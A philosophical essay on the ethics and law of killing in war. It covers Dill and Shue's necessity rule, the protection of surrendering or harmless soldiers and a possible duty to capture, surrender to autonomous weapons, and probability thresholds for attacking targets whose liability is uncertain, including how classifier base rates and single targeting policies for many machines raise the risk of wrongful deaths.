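In *Limiting the Killing in War*, Janina Dill and Henry Shue (2012) reject Walzer and McMahan's shared assumption that the rules of war should track who has kept or lost their rights. Soldiers can't find out how responsible the people they meet in battle are. Even if they could, the harm would not match the responsibility. A person either is or isn't above McMahan's threshold, whereas his injuries may range from a scratch to a slow and painful death. Dill and Shue ask what fault in deciding to fight could make it appropriate for someone to come home quadriplegic. They also think part of the harm in war comes from the conflict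 between groups, and that nothing individual soldiers have done can account for it.

Most soldiers in most wars would have to stop fighting if they followed a strict morality of individual rights. Dill and Shue expect warring parties to ignore rules that are incompatible with all effective military action, so they want the rules to prohibit only killing that isn't necessary for military victory. The rules "permit" the remaining killings only in the sense that they don't prohibit them, and many will still be morally wrong.

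Requiring that killing be necessary restricts very little unless we know what it has to be necessary for. A government could claim that burning cities was necessary to make the enemy surrender. Dill and Shue find an answer in the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, a treaty that banned explosive projectiles under 400 grams. Its preamble states that the only legitimate object in war is "to weaken the military forces of the enemy". This rests on what they call the St. Petersburg assumption, that an army can often win by sufficiently weakening the opposing army, since even a rich and determined country can't resist for long without one.

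Dill and Shue add that an attack must weaken the enemy's forces directly. Bombing a city to break morale might eventually weaken the army too, but they argue that indirect attacks never count as necessary, even if they would be quicker, because direct attacks can be enough to win. They reject the targeted killing of political leaders outside the military for the same reason. They also deny that an army may do whatever would achieve its government's political goals, such as a change of regime.

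The resulting rule allows attacks only on combatants, the people each side has chosen to do its fighting. The officer may attack the driver whether or not he is guilty or dangerous, and whichever side he is on. Dill and Shue acknowledge that this gives the driver's family no moral justification for his death.

It is less clear whether the officer must ask if killing this particular driver is necessary. They say that deciding which combatants to kill, and how many, takes practical judgement, and they cite the trench battles of the First World War and the American "body count" in Vietnam as examples of pointless killing. But they also say that the rules can't in general restrict the killing of combatants. If the officer must judge each case, necessity will protect some soldiers, but the rule won't be as simple as they promise. If the driver may be killed simply because he is a combatant, necessity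 protects civilians but gives him very little protection.

The rule would also leave a small country no permissible way to fight if it could save itself only by attacking enemy civilians. Walzer makes an exception for such emergencies, but Dill and Shue are reluctant to because warring parties routinely claim to be defending themselves. They argue that other countries should come to the threatened country's aid, and that a member of the UN Security Council that vetoed a rescue might share responsibility for any civilians the threatened country killed. This is a reasonable demand to make of the Security Council, but it does little to help the country if no one comes to its aid.

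Dill and Shue claim only that workable rules can protect civilians' rights but not combatants' rights. They don't claim to maximise anything, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites their article as an example of indirect consequentialism. They say they have no idea what it would mean for the protected civilians to be worth more than the unprotected combatants.

### A rule against culpable civilians

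An invented example shows how a rule consequentialist might compare rules, and the limits of that comparison. Suppose someone proposes that the just side may attack civilians who are culpable for an unjust war, such as propagandists who knowingly lied to start it. The rule shortens the war and saves 1,500 lives on balance when only the just side invokes it, but causes 2,500 additional deaths when both sides do.

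If both sides invoke the rule in a proportion p of wars, and only the just side does in the rest, the average number of lives saved per war is:

1,500 × (1 − p) − 2,500 × p = 1,500 − 4,000p

This is zero when p is 0.375, so the rule does more harm than good if both sides invoke it in more than 37.5% of wars. They probably would, because almost every army believes it is on the just side.

Suppose that in both situations the dead include 1,000 culpable civilians. When only the just side invokes the rule, it kills those 1,000 and saves 2,500 other people. When both sides invoke it, the same 1,000 die because of it, as do 1,500 others. If the deaths of culpable civilians don't count, the average number of lives saved per war becomes 2,500 − 4,000p, and the rule fails only when p is above 62.5%. If both sides invoked it in half of all wars, the average would be a net loss of 500 lives per war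 if those deaths count and a net gain of 500 if they don't.

More data about war couldn't settle which way of counting harms is right. The rule consequentialist has to decide whether killing a culpable civilian is a harm that the rules should prevent, which is close to asking whether the civilian is liable to be killed. The same question arises about soldiers. Brandt counts everybody's life, which is clear but leaves him open to the objection about a genocide that lowers the total number of deaths. Dill and Shue avoid this objection by aiming to protect civilians' rights, but they then rely on an account of rights that their rules don't supply.

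### Will armies follow the rules?

A rule saves lives only if it changes what soldiers do. Dill and Shue judge that their rules constrain war as far as anyone can without prohibiting it. They call this judgement almost wholly empirical, but they give no figures on how often armies comply.

Nagel, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, notes that deliberately killing large numbers of civilians was common practice on all sides in the Second World War well before Hiroshima. This history supports the fear that permissions spread from one side to the other. It also shows that armies abandon restraints when the stakes are high, but we can't infer from it how many more people would have died without any restraints.

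Armies also have reasons to break the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the blockade of Germany helped to end the First World War but killed perhaps half a million civilians. The entry also cites a 2009 study by Jason Lyall for the claim that Russia reduced its own combat losses in Chechnya by targeting civilians. Groups often turn to such attacks when everything else has failed or requires too great a sacrifice. These cases don't refute the St. Petersburg assumption, which requires only that attacking the enemy's forces can be enough to win. But obeying the rule sometimes puts an army at a disadvantage, which makes the rule harder to enforce.

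There is even less evidence on whether fewer people die when the law lets soldiers on both sides kill each other. The modern law of war has never limited that permission to the just side, so it provides no record of how armies would behave if it did. The historical cases give some support to an absolute ban on attacking civilians, because they show how readily armies find reasons for exceptions. They provide much less evidence on whether allowing the officer to kill the driver, whichever side she is on, saves lives in the long run.

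## When does the permission to kill a combatant end?

Suppose the truck driver stops at a remote lake on his way back from the depot, undresses and goes for a swim. His truck is empty, and the artillery officer can still see him. If she may kill him because he is a soldier, she may still kill him while he swims. If she may kill him only because of a threat he contributes to, she might have to leave him alone, at least until he gets back in the truck.

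### Surrender, capture and incapacity

The law treats a soldier as a target because he is a soldier, but Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat ("out of the fight"). A soldier is hors de combat if he is in the enemy's power, if he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or if wounds, sickness or unconsciousness leave him unable to defend himself. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. According to a commentary reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, a soldier who lays down his arms doesn't become a prisoner of war until the enemy captures him, so this rule protects him in the meantime.

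The swimmer meets none of these conditions. Blum (2010), in *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers*, notes that the law lets soldiers attack enemies who are asleep, swimming, retreating or probably on leave, without warning them or inviting them to surrender. An old Red Cross commentary on the Geneva Conventions says that only a soldier "who is himself seeking to kill" may be killed. This doesn't protect the swimmer in practice because, as Blum points out, the law presumes that every soldier who isn't hors de combat is seeking to kill.

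In one odd exception, Article 42 forbids shooting at aircrew who parachute from an aircraft in distress, even if they will land behind their own lines and could soon be flying again. Blum traces this rule to admiration for pilots in the First World War. The exception shows that armies can accept a rule that spares healthy enemies who may be fighting again within days.

### The naked soldier

The swimmer is a version of the "naked soldier", an example Walzer took from Robert Graves's war memoir. According to Blum, Walzer is uncomfortable about the case but concludes that the soldier is a legitimate target. He admits individual soldiers aren't always dangerous, but thinks soldiers as a class are.

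Blum finds this unconvincing when a particular soldier is clearly harmless. She also notes that the law requires closer scrutiny of objects than of people. A soldier who shows visitors round a museum exhibition is a lawful target, but a tank on display there isn't, because it contributes nothing to the fighting.

She proposes that attackers should presume soldiers to be dangerous, but spare those they have reason to believe pose little or no threat. This mirrors the rule for civilians, who are protected unless they take part in the fighting. The threat would depend on a soldier's role, activity and location. An army cook does much the same work as a civilian contractor who may not be attacked, and a soldier bathing near his post is more dangerous than one bathing in a distant lake. Harmless soldiers could still die as a side effect of other attacks, or because attackers couldn't distinguish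 them from dangerous ones.

Blum discusses the 1993 shelling of a football match in Sarajevo, where soldiers were playing and about 200 people were watching. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić because of the harm to civilians, but found nothing unlawful in attacking the players. Blum thinks deliberately killing the players was also hard to justify.

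Retreating soldiers are a harder case. In 1991, American aircraft attacked an Iraqi convoy fleeing Kuwait on what reporters called the Highway of Death, and killed hundreds of soldiers. The attack was lawful, and its defenders can say that soldiers who retreat without surrendering may return with better weapons. Blum answers that they might never return, or that the war might end first. This may well have been true of the Iraqis, but an army that falls back ten kilometres to dig in is planning to fight again.

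Blum accepts that a test of threat would have to consider whether the attackers could stop the soldier later. I think this concession matters more than she suggests. Suppose a kidnapper tells his hostage that he will kill her in the morning, and then falls asleep. If she can escape only by killing him, most of us would say that she may, although he is harmless while he sleeps. The timing of a threat seems to matter mainly because a victim with more time usually has other options. A bomber crew asleep before a dawn raid on a city is like the kidnapper if nobody can stop the raid once they take off. So to decide whether to spare the swimmer, we have to ask not only whether he is dangerous now, but also what he will do later and whether anything short of killing him would prevent it.

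Janina Dill objects that a rule based on individual threats would be too vague and complex for soldiers to apply. In *A Comment on Janina Dill's "Should International Law Ensure the Moral Acceptability of War?"* (Opinio Juris 2013), Blum replies that soldiers already make far more complicated targeting decisions than they used to. In her earlier article, she adds that senior commanders, not frightened young soldiers, decided to attack the convoy. She admits that her rule would make lawful fighting more expensive and would demand more of advanced armies than of poor ones.

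### A duty to capture?

Blum also proposes that, whenever feasible, attackers should capture or disable an enemy instead of killing him. In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, Ryan Goodman (2013) defends a narrower duty and argues that it is already part of the law. He imagines special forces who find an enemy commander in the shower with his back to them. They could easily seize him, but they shoot him in the back of the head.

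The modern dispute about such cases began with Section IX of the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), a guide to the existing law. It states that force against a lawful target "must not exceed what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose". One example is an unarmed civilian sitting in a restaurant and phoning in targets to an attacking air force. If the side under attack firmly controls the area, it may be able to arrest him without endangering anyone. The ICRC expects the rule to make little difference in large battles but much more in places such as occupied territory. The rule doesn't require attackers to take extra risk to capture an armed enemy.

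Some of the experts whom the ICRC consulted thought that soldiers may kill an enemy only if they can't capture him, while others denied that soldiers have any such duty to capture. But none of them claimed that soldiers must accept more risk to save an enemy's life, or that they may kill him when there is clearly no military need.

Israel's Supreme Court had already gone further in its 2006 judgment on the targeted killing of militants. It held that soldiers may not attack a civilian who is taking part in hostilities if they can use a less harmful means, such as arrest. It said the risk to soldiers can be "so great" that they don't have to attempt an arrest, which suggests that they must accept some risk. However, the court classed the militants as civilians, and Blum reports that it took the requirement to use less harmful means from Israeli constitutional law. The judgment is therefore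 weak evidence of what international law requires of soldiers when they attack enemy soldiers.

Goodman relies mainly on Article 35 of the Protocol, which bans methods of warfare that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The only legitimate aim in attacking an enemy is to put him out of action, so his death is superfluous if capture would do that just as well. The duty to capture applies only when killing is manifestly unnecessary, and it could fall mainly on the commanders who plan an operation. In another of Goodman's cases, an enemy fighter is trapped at the bottom of a well with a handgun and no food. The platoon that finds him drops three grenades on him, although it is under no time pressure.

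Michael Schmitt, who replied to Goodman in *Wound, capture, or kill* (2013), had already raised an objection to the ICRC's rule, and Goodman takes it seriously. The Protocol explicitly requires attackers to choose the target that endangers civilians least when several would give a similar advantage, but it has no such rule for combatants. Schmitt also argues that armies that choose capture are following policy rather than a legal duty. In *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*, Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013) argue that soldiers may use lethal force against identified enemy fighters as a first resort. In a reply on Lawfare, they also criticize Goodman for relying on commentators instead of on what states have agreed.

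Scholars disagree about what one of those commentators, Henri Meyrowitz, meant. Opinio Juris' *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013) argues that he was writing about weapons that make a disabled soldier die of his wounds after the battle. Goodman answered on Lawfare that Meyrowitz also condemned bombarding defeated, encircled or retreating troops who are practically defenceless and have no chance to surrender. That would be a reason to doubt that the attack on the Iraqi convoy was lawful, but it doesn't establish a general duty to capture.

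Schmitt seems right that the treaty never spells out such a duty. But killing the commander in the shower seems to serve no legitimate purpose if the soldiers could just as safely take him prisoner. Goodman quotes a report of the 2008 expert meeting, according to which no expert thought it would be appropriate in practice to kill unarmed enemies who clearly could have been captured without undue risk.

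### Does an unnecessary killing wrong the enemy?

Suppose the commander in the shower is directing an unjust invasion. On McMahan's account, he is liable to be killed if that is the only way to stop him. But philosophers can disagree about whether he is still liable when the soldiers could easily capture him.

If necessity is part of liability, a combatant isn't liable to be killed when soldiers can stop him without killing him. He has lost his right only against the harm needed to stop him, so killing him wrongs him, much as killing a bystander would. If necessity is a separate constraint, he has lost his right not to be killed and has less of a complaint of his own, but the soldiers still act wrongly because they destroy a human life needlessly.

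This affects whether people may defend themselves. Suppose a woman could stop a knife attacker with pepper spray but reaches for her gun. Even if he has kept his right not to be shot, killing her in self-defence would also be unnecessary, because he could save himself by dropping the knife. Treating necessity as part of liability is therefore more plausible, since it doesn't imply that he may kill her, which would be hard to accept. The commander, however, can't save himself by surrendering, because he doesn't know the soldiers are there.

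Walzer thinks a soldier loses his right to life just by fighting, so he can't make that loss depend on whether killing the soldier is necessary. He would need another basis for any duty to capture, perhaps humanity. For Benbaji and Statman, the duty would be a term of the agreement between states. Soldiers would then have given up any claim to be captured instead of killed if Schmitt is right about the law, but kept it if Goodman is. It seems strange that whether the soldiers wrong the commander should depend on how lawyers read a 1977 treaty. On Scanlon's theory, the commander could reasonably reject a principle that let them kill him when sparing him would burden nobody.

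Consequentialists weigh the harm of an unnecessary death against the harm of avoiding it. Suppose soldiers can either kill an enemy without any danger to themselves or capture him with a probability r that one of them dies. If every life counts equally and nothing else is at stake, they should capture him even if r is 90%, because the expected number of deaths is then 0.9 instead of one. If his life counts for a fifth of theirs, perhaps because he is partly responsible for an unjust threat, they should capture him only if r is below 20%. The ICRC's rule sets this limit at zero, while the Israeli court sets it higher but gives no figure. A limit of zero is difficult to defend if the enemy is a conscript who bears almost no responsibility, since it lets soldiers kill him to avoid even the slightest additional danger.

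### A weapon with no life to lose

Soldiers who kill an enemy they might have captured usually justify it by saying that capturing him would have put them in danger. A machine has no life to lose, so one argument for autonomous weapons is that they could wait where we couldn't reasonably expect a soldier to. A robot could sit by the well until the trapped man gave up. If he shot it, the army would lose only equipment, and hardly anyone thinks a security guard may kill a man to stop him smashing a camera.

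This argument doesn't require a new moral principle. Even the ICRC's rule demands more restraint when capturing an enemy puts nobody at risk. Blum similarly argues that better sensors and unmanned weapons make it less necessary for advanced armies to kill every enemy soldier they find. The legal scholar Paul Kahn, whose work she discusses, goes further, arguing that combatants may kill each other only while both sides are at risk. Otherwise, he thinks, war becomes policing, in which only the guilty should suffer. Kahn's view seems too strong. If a drone crew could have stopped the genocide of the Yazidis without endangering themselves, their safety would hardly have been a reason to let it continue.

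The argument for waiting also doesn't apply when the attacker isn't killing in self-defence. The truck driver never threatened the artillery officer. She killed him to stop the fuel, so a machine in her place would have had the same reason to fire. Blum notes that robots make it harder to say whom or what an enemy soldier threatens. A man aiming at a robot may threaten nobody, or he may be about to kill the infantry walking behind it. If comrades or civilians are in danger, the machine should wait no longer than a soldier willing to die for them would.

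The loss of the machine can also lead to deaths later. Suppose a robot guarding a bridge calls on an enemy soldier to surrender. There is a 30% chance that he does, a 20% chance that he destroys the robot, and a 50% chance that the robot has to kill him. Firing at once would certainly kill him, so waiting saves half a life on average. But waiting also leads to an average of 0.2 × d other deaths, where d is the average number of people who die if the robot is lost. If all lives count equally, the robot should wait as long as d is below 2.5. If the soldier's life counts for a fifth as much as the others, d has to be below 0.5. The robot should therefore wait if it is guarding an empty bridge, but not if its loss would lead to the massacre of a village behind the bridge.

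Enemy soldiers would adapt too. If they knew that robots always held their fire, they could walk up and disable them, and commanders would soon stop sending such robots.

Some weapons can't wait for long or take prisoners. A small exploding drone with ten minutes of battery left can only attack or be called off. But a commander who could have sent a patrol to make an arrest can't excuse the killing by saying the drone couldn't capture anyone. Goodman makes a similar point about planners who give soldiers nothing but machine guns to clear unarmed civilians off a bridge.

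### Surrendering to a machine

Article 41 protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, whether or not a human enemy is there to see him. If he drops his rifle and raises his hands in front of an autonomous weapon, he is hors de combat even if its software can't recognise the gesture. The people who sent the weapon are responsible for making sure it doesn't attack him. A human operator who sees him through a drone's camera can hold fire and send someone to collect him. If nobody is watching, the weapon would have to recognise the surrender and keep recognising it as he moves. If he walks away because his own side is shelling the field, the weapon could mistake this for an attempt to escape.

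It is also unclear when a soldier is in a machine's power. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, Umbrello and Wood treat hors de combat status as dependent on context, which plausibly includes the weapon's capabilities. Suppose an armed drone hovers above an unarmed infantryman who can't outrun it, hide from it or damage it. Goodman reads Article 41 as protecting soldiers who are completely defenceless and at the enemy's mercy, so the infantryman might already be hors de combat without having surrendered. Corn and colleagues would presumably disagree, since they think the authority to kill lasts until a soldier is disabled, is captured or shows that he is surrendering.

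Goodman's reading is attractive if the drone can keep the infantryman where he is until troops arrive. If it can't, he is at its mercy only in the sense that it could kill him, which is true of almost anyone under a drone, including the truck driver in the lake. The officer could use a loudspeaker to order the driver to surrender, but he is forty kilometres behind his own front and would have to cross his own army's lines to do so. Her realistic options are still to kill him or leave him alone, and the right choice depends on what he would do once he was back in his truck.

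## What if the attacker cannot be sure the target is liable?

The artillery officer knows more about the truck driver than many attackers know about the people they kill. She has seen his uniform, and earlier reports identified his unit. But suppose the reports were wrong, and the man is a farmer in an old army jacket, taking drinking water to a village in a truck the army sold years ago. The officer had no reason to doubt the reports, so she ordered the strike. Either the strike was wrong and she has an excellent excuse, or it was permissible despite its terrible result.

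### The facts and the evidence

Killing the farmer was impermissible in the fact-relative sense because he was doing nothing that could make him liable. It may still have been permissible in the evidence-relative sense, which concerns what someone may do given the information she has.

Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, argues that the ethics of killing mostly needs the evidence-relative sense of necessity. In his example, a man shoots his attacker dead, not knowing that a hidden button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. The killing was unnecessary if judged by the facts. Lazar calls that standard "a very short route to pacifism", because hardly any defensive killing would meet it, since a bullet in exactly the right place would nearly always disable an attacker without killing her.

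People in doubt also can't just choose the option most likely to be right on the actual facts. *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, Underwood's 2019 Oxford thesis, discusses another of Lazar's cases. Ruth is about to murder Bruce, who has time to use one weapon. A rocket-propelled grenade would certainly kill her. There are also two pistols, only one of them loaded. He could stop her with the loaded one without killing her, but he doesn't know which it is. Each pistol has a 50% chance of being the right choice, whereas the grenade is certain to do more harm than necessary. Most people think Bruce may use the grenade, because he need not accept a 50% risk of death to spare his would-be murderer.

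The officer may have been permitted to order the strike, but it doesn't follow that the farmer was liable. People become liable through their own conduct, and the farmer didn't make the mistake in his enemy's files. It seems best to say that permission depends on the attacker's evidence, while liability depends on the facts. On this view, the officer acted permissibly but still wronged the farmer, which explains why she would owe his family more than regret.

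It is harder to say whether good evidence can protect the attacker's right to life. In the full version of McMahan's case of the frightened householder, the visitor is the identical twin of an escaped mass murderer. The twin doesn't know about the escape and is walking up to the house to ask for a telephone. The householder reasonably believes he must shoot to save his family. McMahan originally considered the householder liable. Underwood finds it intolerable that someone could lose his right to life by doing what he reasonably took to be his duty, and reports that McMahan now agrees. If neither man is liable, perhaps each may defend himself, like the two drivers in the desert. But Underwood points out that appealing to evidence doesn't remove luck from the case, because the twin's safety still depends on what others reasonably believe about him.

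### The legal rule on doubt

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, attackers must consider a person a civilian "in case of doubt". The article doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. If any doubt counted, armies could attack almost nobody, and some states have said they don't read the article this way. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

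The United States has not ratified the Protocol. According to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series of posts from West Point's Lieber Institute, the 2016 edition of the US military's law of war manual denied that customary law contains any such presumption. The 2023 revision adopted one, so commanders must now presume that people are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. When the Department of Defense announced the change, it stressed that commanders may still act quickly on a good-faith assessment of what they know.

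It isn't clear how much this changes. Michael Meier argues in Articles of War that the presumption already reflected American practice, but another contributor disputes this. In another post there, a former combat soldier and military lawyer objects that the manual sets no precise standard for overcoming the presumption, and worries that it could demand more certainty than soldiers in combat usually have. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold at which an attacker is "certain enough", partly because armies don't choose targets that way.

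The rule also covers only doubt about whether someone is a civilian. It doesn't protect a man who is certainly a soldier but may bear no responsibility for an unjust threat. On McMahan's account, the attacker needs to consider both kinds of doubt.

### How sure is sure enough?

The usual way to handle such doubts is to weigh each possible result by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes this as the orthodox approach to choice under uncertainty outside ethics. Let p be the probability that the target is liable, B the benefit of killing him if he is, and C the moral cost of killing him if he isn't. Attacking is better than doing nothing if:

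p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the lowest acceptable probability:

p > C / (B + C)

If wrongly killing someone is 20 times as bad as killing a liable target is good, p has to exceed 20/21, or about 95%.

The attacker needs less confidence that the target is liable when killing him would do more good. Lazar imagines a CIA drone pilot who has a man in her sights but is unsure of his identity. In one version she is looking for the second-in-command of Islamic State, and in the other for a low-level member. If killing the commander would do five times as much good, the confidence she needs drops from 95% to 80%. An innocent man who looks like the commander therefore has less protection than one who looks like a low-level member. This is uncomfortable but difficult to avoid if stopping the commander would save many other innocent people.

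Passing the threshold shows only that attacking is better than doing nothing. Suppose the officer is 97% sure about the driver, and take B as 1 and C as 20. The expected value of attacking now is 0.97 − 0.6, or 0.37. If she watches for another hour, she will know for certain who he is, but he has a 30% chance of getting away first. The expected value of waiting is 0.7 × 0.97, or about 0.68, because she will attack only if he is liable. She should wait, even though her confidence already exceeds the threshold of about 95%.

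The probability also has to account for everything that liability depends on. Suppose the officer is 98% sure that the driver is a soldier but only 90% sure that her own country's cause is just. On the responsibility account, he is liable only if she is right about both, so p is at most about 88%. The same would hold for every other enemy soldier, so a 95% threshold would forbid her to fight at all. If killing a soldier who isn't liable is less serious than killing a civilian who isn't liable, as Lazar argues, the threshold for soldiers could be lower. With C at five times B, it would be about 83%. However, she would have to justify the lower threshold by how serious the wrong is, not by the fact that it lets her fight.

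### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong half the time

An attacker also has to estimate p, and can easily overestimate it. Suppose an army uses a classifier, software that sorts people into groups, to identify combatants in a district of 10,000 people. Five per cent of them are combatants, and the classifier correctly identifies 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians.

| | In the district | Flagged as combatants |
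|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 500 | 475 |
| Civilians | 9,500 | 475 |

Half of the people the classifier flags are civilians. It wrongly flags only one civilian in 20, but civilians outnumber combatants 19 to 1. A commander who concludes from "95% accurate" that a flagged man is 95% likely to be a combatant has ignored the base rate, the share of combatants in the population. In a trench where 95% of the people were combatants, more than 99% of those flagged by the same classifier would be combatants.

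To reach the threshold of 20/21 in the district, the classifier would have to flag no more than about one civilian in 400 while still finding 95% of the combatants. If a second check had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first classifier's, 95% of the people flagged by both would be combatants, just short of the threshold. But errors are often not independent. A classifier that misidentifies a farmer's irrigation pipe as a rocket launcher may do so again from another angle, and a tired analyst looking at the same picture may make the same mistake.

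### Two attacks at 96 per cent

Many deontologists don't want to weigh the wrong of killing an innocent person against benefits. Absolutists, who think such killing is always wrong, have the most trouble with uncertainty. They can't forbid every act that might kill an innocent person, because that would rule out driving a friend to the airport. The obvious solution is to permit an attack only if the attacker's confidence that the target is liable meets a fixed threshold, such as 95%.

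It is hard to say why the threshold should be 95% rather than 94%. Smith and Jackson (2006) raise a more serious problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, two skiers are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. You may kill a skier who is doing this on purpose, but not one who is unaware of the danger.

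Suppose you are 96% sure that each skier is acting on purpose, and that the two probabilities are independent. If you must be at least 95% sure before you shoot, you may shoot either one. But the probability that both are acting on purpose is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, so you may not shoot both. Judging each shot separately would let you kill them with two bullets but not with a single bullet that hits both, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

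Small chances of error add up over the many attacks in a war. If an army is 95% sure that each target is liable and its errors are independent, then after 14 attacks it is more likely than not to have killed at least one person who wasn't liable. After 1,000 attacks, it should expect to have killed about 50 such people.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that the threshold should apply to each possible victim. Neither skier faces more than a 4% risk of wrongful death, so neither can complain that you also shot the other. This fits the idea that rights belong to individuals, but Michael Huemer points out an odd implication. With a 95% threshold, an army could carry out 1,000 attacks at 96% certainty, which would kill about 40 people who weren't liable, but not a single attack at 94%. The original problem also recurs when several risky acts threaten the same person. If five shells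 each have a 4% chance of killing a farmer in his house, he has about an 18% chance of dying.

Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive a threshold instead of stipulating one. He relies on stochastic dominance, which he illustrates with two tickets for a coin toss. One pays $1 for heads and the other pays $2 for tails. The second is better, however much more $2 is worth than $1, because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2.

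Tarsney applies this to someone who can't remember whether he promised to help a friend. If keeping a promise is better than any ordinary benefit and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss, then helping dominates once he is at least 50% likely to have promised. The same reasoning would forbid an attack if the target was at least 50% likely not to be liable.

This threshold is far too low for killing, though it isn't arbitrary. Almost nobody thinks a soldier may shoot someone who is 49% likely to be an innocent farmer. The reasoning also assumes that sparing an innocent person is better than any ordinary benefit, while stopping a liable attacker is only an ordinary benefit. That ranking is strange if stopping him would save ten lives. Tarsney also offers a solution to the problem of the two skiers, though he admits it is intuitively imperfect.

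### Lazar, Haque and Underwood

Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, rejects fixed thresholds, including one modelled on proof beyond reasonable doubt. He thinks deontologists should use decision theory but give rights great weight in it. The expected-value rule above is a simple version of this. It avoids the problem of the skiers because the expected values of separate attacks add up, so if each attack is worth carrying out, both together are too. If C is 20 times B, attacking a target who is 96% likely to be liable has an expected value of 0.96B − 0.8B, or 0.16B, and two such attacks have an expected value of 0.32B.

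The drawback is that an army can then trade off rights. A thousand attacks, each with a 96% chance that the target is liable, would have an expected value of 160, so the rule would approve them although about 40 of the victims would not be liable. Absolutists will find this hard to accept. They could instead put a ceiling on the value of saving lives. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving any number of lives is worth less than 100, while killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. Then saving lives can never justify killing someone who is certainly innocent, but saving enough lives can justify an almost 10% risk of killing an innocent person.

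The ceiling brings back the problem of the skiers. Suppose an attack on a target who is 95% likely to be liable would save lives worth 60. Its expected benefit is 57 and its expected harm is 50, so it is permissible. A second attack like it would raise the total expected harm to 100, but the ceiling keeps the combined benefit below 100. Each attack is therefore permissible on its own, but carrying out both is not.

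Lazar also argues that the risk an attacker takes affects how seriously she wrongs an innocent victim, not just how much we should blame her. If two soldiers each kill a farmer, one 99% sure that he is a fighter and the other only 60% sure, the second does something worse. This seems right, since the second is willing to shoot many more people like the farmer.

The legal philosopher Adil Haque gives more weight to belief than to expected value. In *Law and Morality at War* (2017), he ties the permission to kill to what a soldier can reasonably believe about her target. A stricter proposal, which Tarsney attributes to Isaacs, would require her to know that she isn't violating a constraint.

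Such standards help explain why some evidence seems inadequate however high the probability. Suppose 96 of the 100 men in a compound are fighters, and an officer knows nothing else about the man at the gate. He is probably a fighter, but many people would want some evidence about him in particular, such as the officer having seen him load a mortar. But appealing to belief doesn't solve the problem of repeated attacks. An army could reasonably believe of each of its 1,000 targets that he was a fighter, while also reasonably believing that some of them weren't.

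Underwood thinks soldiers should choose the option most likely to make harm fall on the people most responsible for the threat. On his view, Bruce may use the grenade even if doing so wrongs Ruth by harming her unnecessarily. It is Ruth's fault that one of them has to risk being wronged, so it is fairer for Bruce to wrong her for certain than to accept a 50% chance that she wrongs him.

Underwood presents this as an alternative to Lazar's approach, but the two are similar in practice. Both multiply probabilities by moral weights and give less weight to harm to a culpable attacker. Underwood objects that, on Lazar's approach, Bruce can reasonably believe that using the grenade is permissible given the facts, which he knows is false. But Lazar claims only that using it is permissible given Bruce's evidence, which can be true even if it is impermissible given the facts.

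Underwood's other main objection is that Lazar's approach leaves people's rights subject to luck, and he thinks repeated strikes make this worse. He imagines the drone pilot carrying out 100 strikes. In one she saves 25 people, and in a later one she kills an innocent man by mistake while saving only five. Underwood objects that she can't use the 25 lives again to justify the later killing. He is right, but if each strike was worth the risk given what she knew beforehand, Lazar's approach doesn't require her to count lives saved in other strikes.

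### One policy and many machines

When 1,000 soldiers each decide to fire when 95% sure that the target is liable, each can say that she took only a 5% risk of killing someone who wasn't. Somebody who sets that threshold for 1,000 copies of a weapon can't say this, because she makes a single decision, like the marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet, and she can expect about 50 wrongful deaths to follow from it.

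Armies may increasingly face such decisions. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that the military's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. But a commander who routinely approves whatever one program recommends is also applying a single policy many times.

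The policy may be permissible even if we expect it to cause 50 wrongful deaths. Every large criminal justice system will imprison some innocent people, but few of us conclude that there should be no prisons. Sven Ove Hansson suggests that we may expose someone to a risk only if this is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. People who might be wrongly convicted also benefit from living under the law. It is much harder to argue that a farmer in an enemy district benefits from the weapons, unless they replace something more dangerous to him, such as artillery.

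The person setting the policy should also consider how the errors are related. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the software has a flaw that makes it mistake farmers for fighters in all 1,000 attacks, and that otherwise it makes no mistakes. Each attack still has a 5% chance of killing a farmer, and the expected number of wrongful deaths is still 50, but now either nobody is wrongly killed or 1,000 people are. If the army paused after the first 20 attacks to find out whom it had killed, it could discover the flaw and cancel the rest, reducing the expected number of wrongful deaths from 50 to one. Someone who assessed each attack separately would see no reason to pause.

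Human soldiers can share errors too. If their government has deceived them about whether the war is just, almost all of them may be wrong about almost every enemy they kill, and checking the first 20 bodies won't reveal the mistake.

However, judging only the policy as a whole would be dangerous. Suppose the army is certain that 900 of its targets at the front are liable, but only 50% sure about each of 100 men in a market town. Its average confidence is 95%, and it should expect about 50 wrongful deaths, all of them in the town. The men there could fairly object that the army's certainty about soldiers at the front is no reason to shoot at anyone in the town.

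## What would each framework require a machine to know?

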